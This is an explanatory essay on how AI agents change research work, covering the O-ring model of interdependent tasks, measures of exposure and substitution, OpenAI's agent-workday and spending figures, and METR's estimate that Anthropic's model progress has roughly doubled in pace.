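In Amdahl's law, the remaining work is slow, but a step done badly can also ruin the rest. OpenAI describes its research as a loop in which people design an improvement, write evaluations, build infrastructure, catch bugs and add the ideas that work to a large training run. A failure in any part can hold back the whole loop.

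Kremer (1993) built a model of this kind of work in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Leaving out capital, the model is:

output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here n is the number of steps, B is the output per step if everything goes perfectly, and each q is the quality of one step, from 0 to 1. Because the qualities multiply, excellent work on one step can't make up for a failure on another.

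Suppose a product takes ten steps to make and is worth $10,000 if all ten succeed and nothing otherwise. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time, and the product is worth $5,987 on average. If the firm gives one step to an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the average drops to $5,042. The agent must therefore save more than $945 in wages on that step to be worth using.

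Good automation has the opposite effect, making people who do the remaining steps well more valuable. If agents raise nine of the steps to 99%, improving the tenth from 95% to 99% is worth $365 per product, compared with $252 when the other nine were at 95%.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can spend the time they save on the steps they keep. For example, a person with ten hours for ten steps might do a step at 90% quality in one hour and at 95% in two. Working alone, the person achieves 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the maximum output. If an agent takes five of the steps at 90% quality, the person can spend two hours on each of the others, and output rises to 46% of the maximum. That is an increase of almost a third, even though the agent does its steps no better than the person did and the person still works ten hours.

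Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, adding up the ones AI could do overstates how many workers it will displace. A worker's income can even rise as AI takes over part of the job. Workers are protected in this way only while they still do an important task better than any machine.

### Reorganising around the weak step

The O-ring model assumes a fixed list of steps, but firms can change the list. They can add a reviewer. If the reviewer catches and repairs four out of five failures, the success rate of each step rises from 95% to 99%, and the chance that all ten succeed rises from 60% to 90%. Firms can also remove a step that agents often fail, for example by buying a standard database instead of having agents maintain a custom one, or they can have one specialist do that step for many projects.

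*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models another option, grouping the steps that AI does so that they follow one another. If an agent does every second step of a ten-step job, a person has to check its work five times. If the firm can rearrange the job so that the agent does five steps in a row, one check at the end may be enough. It can then make sense to give the agent a step that a person does better, because leaving that step with the person would interrupt the agent's sequence.

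Firms can take decades to reorganise work around a new technology. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) describes how factories gained little from electric motors while they kept layouts designed for steam engines. The large gains came in the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations, once firms had built factories in which each machine had its own motor.

The O-ring model therefore describes the first year or two after a firm adopts agents better than the period after it has redesigned the work. Software firms still seem to be in the early phase, since agents write much more code but the need to review it has held back output. AI may spread faster than electric motors did because firms don't have to rebuild their factories, but they still have to decide who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake.

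### Exposure, use, substitution and employment

Claims about AI and jobs often confuse four quantities: exposure, use, substitution and change in employment. In the firm with ten clerks, suppose the agent could do all 200 weekly hours of data entry, which is 25% of the firm's work. Exposure is then 25%. The clerks give the agent 120 hours' worth, so use is 15%. They retype 40 hours' worth by hand because they don't trust those results, so the agent replaces 80 hours of their labour and substitution is 10%. The clerks spend those 80 hours cleaning up old records, so employment does not change.

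Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. About 15% of all tasks were exposed with the model alone, and between 47% and 56% with software built around it. These figures come from judgments by people and by GPT-4 about what might be possible, so they don't measure whether employers use the software.

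*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) studied what people ask ChatGPT to do at work. It found that 16.8% of work-related messages concerned tasks that historically belonged to another occupation. Among messages about occupation-specific tasks, the share was 43.5%. Marketing and engineering tasks spread most widely to other occupations.

This complicates any estimate that adds up tasks by occupation. When an accountant writes an advertisement with ChatGPT, a marketer may have lost an hour of work, or the firm may have an advertisement it would never have paid for. In both cases the accountant's job has grown, and the message to ChatGPT looks the same.

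Few current measures come close to measuring how much human labour AI replaces. One that does is the share of Anthropic's research and development work led by Claude, which reached 26% in August. But people still supervise this work and would not have done all of it without Claude, so the share of human labour that Claude replaced is probably lower than 26%.

Using records from ADP, a large US payroll company, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied employment after the arrival of ChatGPT in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. After accounting for firm-wide changes, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found nothing similar in Denmark, where chatbots had changed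 workers' earnings and hours by no more than about 1%.

Both results may be right. The Danish study mainly shows that people who already had jobs kept their hours and pay, and firms can hire fewer beginners without changing either. Both studies predate the agents of 2026, and neither observed an agent doing the tasks that the missing workers would have done. The American result could partly reflect other changes in hiring that affected the same occupations.

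### Agent workdays and spending at OpenAI

AI research is a useful case because the companies doing it have published measures of both its inputs and its outputs. In its November report, OpenAI sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs, and counts its staff's use of agents as an input.

The best-known of these figures is from September. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Before June, the ratio had been below one. The calculation is:

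agent-workdays per human workday = total running time of all agents / total human working time

At 3.1 agent workdays per human research day, agents ran for 24.8 hours for every eight-hour human workday, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Several agents can run at once, and the total includes agents that other agents started. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) gives the example of four agents that together run for about 25 hours. The ratio would be 3.1 whether they produced five useful experiments, produced three useful ones and two dead ends, or spent much of the day retrying failures.

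Converting running time into human labour requires knowing how fast the agents work and how much of their output is useful. If they work five times as fast as a person and half their output is useful, 3.1 agent-workdays are equivalent to 7.75 human workdays. If they work at a person's speed and a tenth of their output is useful, the equivalent is 0.31. Running the same agents on computers that are twice as fast would halve the ratio to 1.55 without reducing the work done. The figure shows that researchers now keep several agents busy, but it doesn't set a lower limit on the labour replaced.

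Spending has the same weakness. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The median was $2,400 a day in the November report, and Udinmwen mentions researchers using up to $23,000. Emberson fitted a trend to the data for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, and the median's two doublings since August roughly match that trend.

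Suppose a researcher costs the company $4,000 a day. At $2,400, the agents cost 60% as much, but they don't necessarily do 60% of a researcher's work. The company still employs the researcher, so the agents add to its labour. OpenAI also supplies its own computing power and does not pay list prices. If it halved those prices, measured spending would immediately halve too. Rising spending is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI thinks the agents are worth the money than it would be for an outside firm that pays full price.

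Agent use has grown throughout OpenAI, measured by the amount of text agents write. The company reported that from November 2025 to June 2026, the median amount per active user rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. No department's output grew 56-fold, which is another reason to distinguish agent use from the work a department produces.

The September report contains one sign of replaced labour. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical help channel also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. Agents now answer questions that colleagues used to answer. OpenAI does not give the number of hours saved. The team that stopped its sessions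 used the time to improve its systems, so agents replaced some of its labour without any loss of employment.

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments each in August than at any other time since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, starts instead with the models that the research produces. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October and interviewed about 15 employees.

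The central measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared two rates of growth:

acceleration = yearly rise in AECI since October 2025 / yearly rise from March 2024 to October 2025

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is less certain of its broader judgment that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, and said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

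The estimated acceleration depends on which models are included. When METR included models from all developers, it was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading hard to defend.

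METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the faster rise in scores in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, is not the explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace instead of 1.9 times, since a fifth of the extra 0.9 is about 0.2. But METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports.

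The evidence Anthropic removed from the published assessment included measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

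### From faster progress to replaced researchers

To double the pace of progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra wrote as a METR employee who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on its training compute as well as on better algorithms. Training compute did not grow faster than before, so progress in algorithms has to make up the whole difference, and must have sped up by perhaps two to three times. Finding better algorithms, in turn, takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. In a simple economic model:

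labour speed-up = (speed-up in algorithmic progress)^(1/β)

Here β is the importance of labour relative to experiments. Cotra sets it at one half, so the labour speed-up is two to three squared, or four to nine. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

The labour speed-up depends heavily on β, which nobody knows well. If algorithmic progress speeds up 2.5-fold, the labour speed-up is 3.7-fold for a β of 0.7, 6.3-fold for 0.5, and 21-fold for 0.3.

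Staff polls are not much help in choosing between these. Some answers in informal polls at Anthropic in October were as high as 12, close to Cotra's figure, but METR gave them little weight because respondents had not thought about them for long. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

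Thomas Kwa's best guess at the labour speed-up, based on Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code, was lower, at 2.5 times. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa's figure covers coding agents in the second quarter, so some of the difference from ten may be real progress since then. On Cotra's model, though, a 2.5-fold labour speed-up would make algorithmic progress only 1.6 times as fast, too little to double the overall pace. Either labour sped up a great deal within a few months, or one of the two models is wrong, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. A trial comparing research with and without AI could help decide between these explanations, but it would be very hard to run one long enough to measure progress in AI models.

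Even a tenfold speed-up would not mean that AI had replaced nine researchers in ten. Cotra assumes that the number of human researchers has kept growing at about its old rate, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. People still do the steps that delay the rest. One also cannot count the people Anthropic would have needed to hire to get the same result without AI, because ten researchers do not get ten times as much done as one, and Cotra doubts that any number of new staff could have sped up the work this much.
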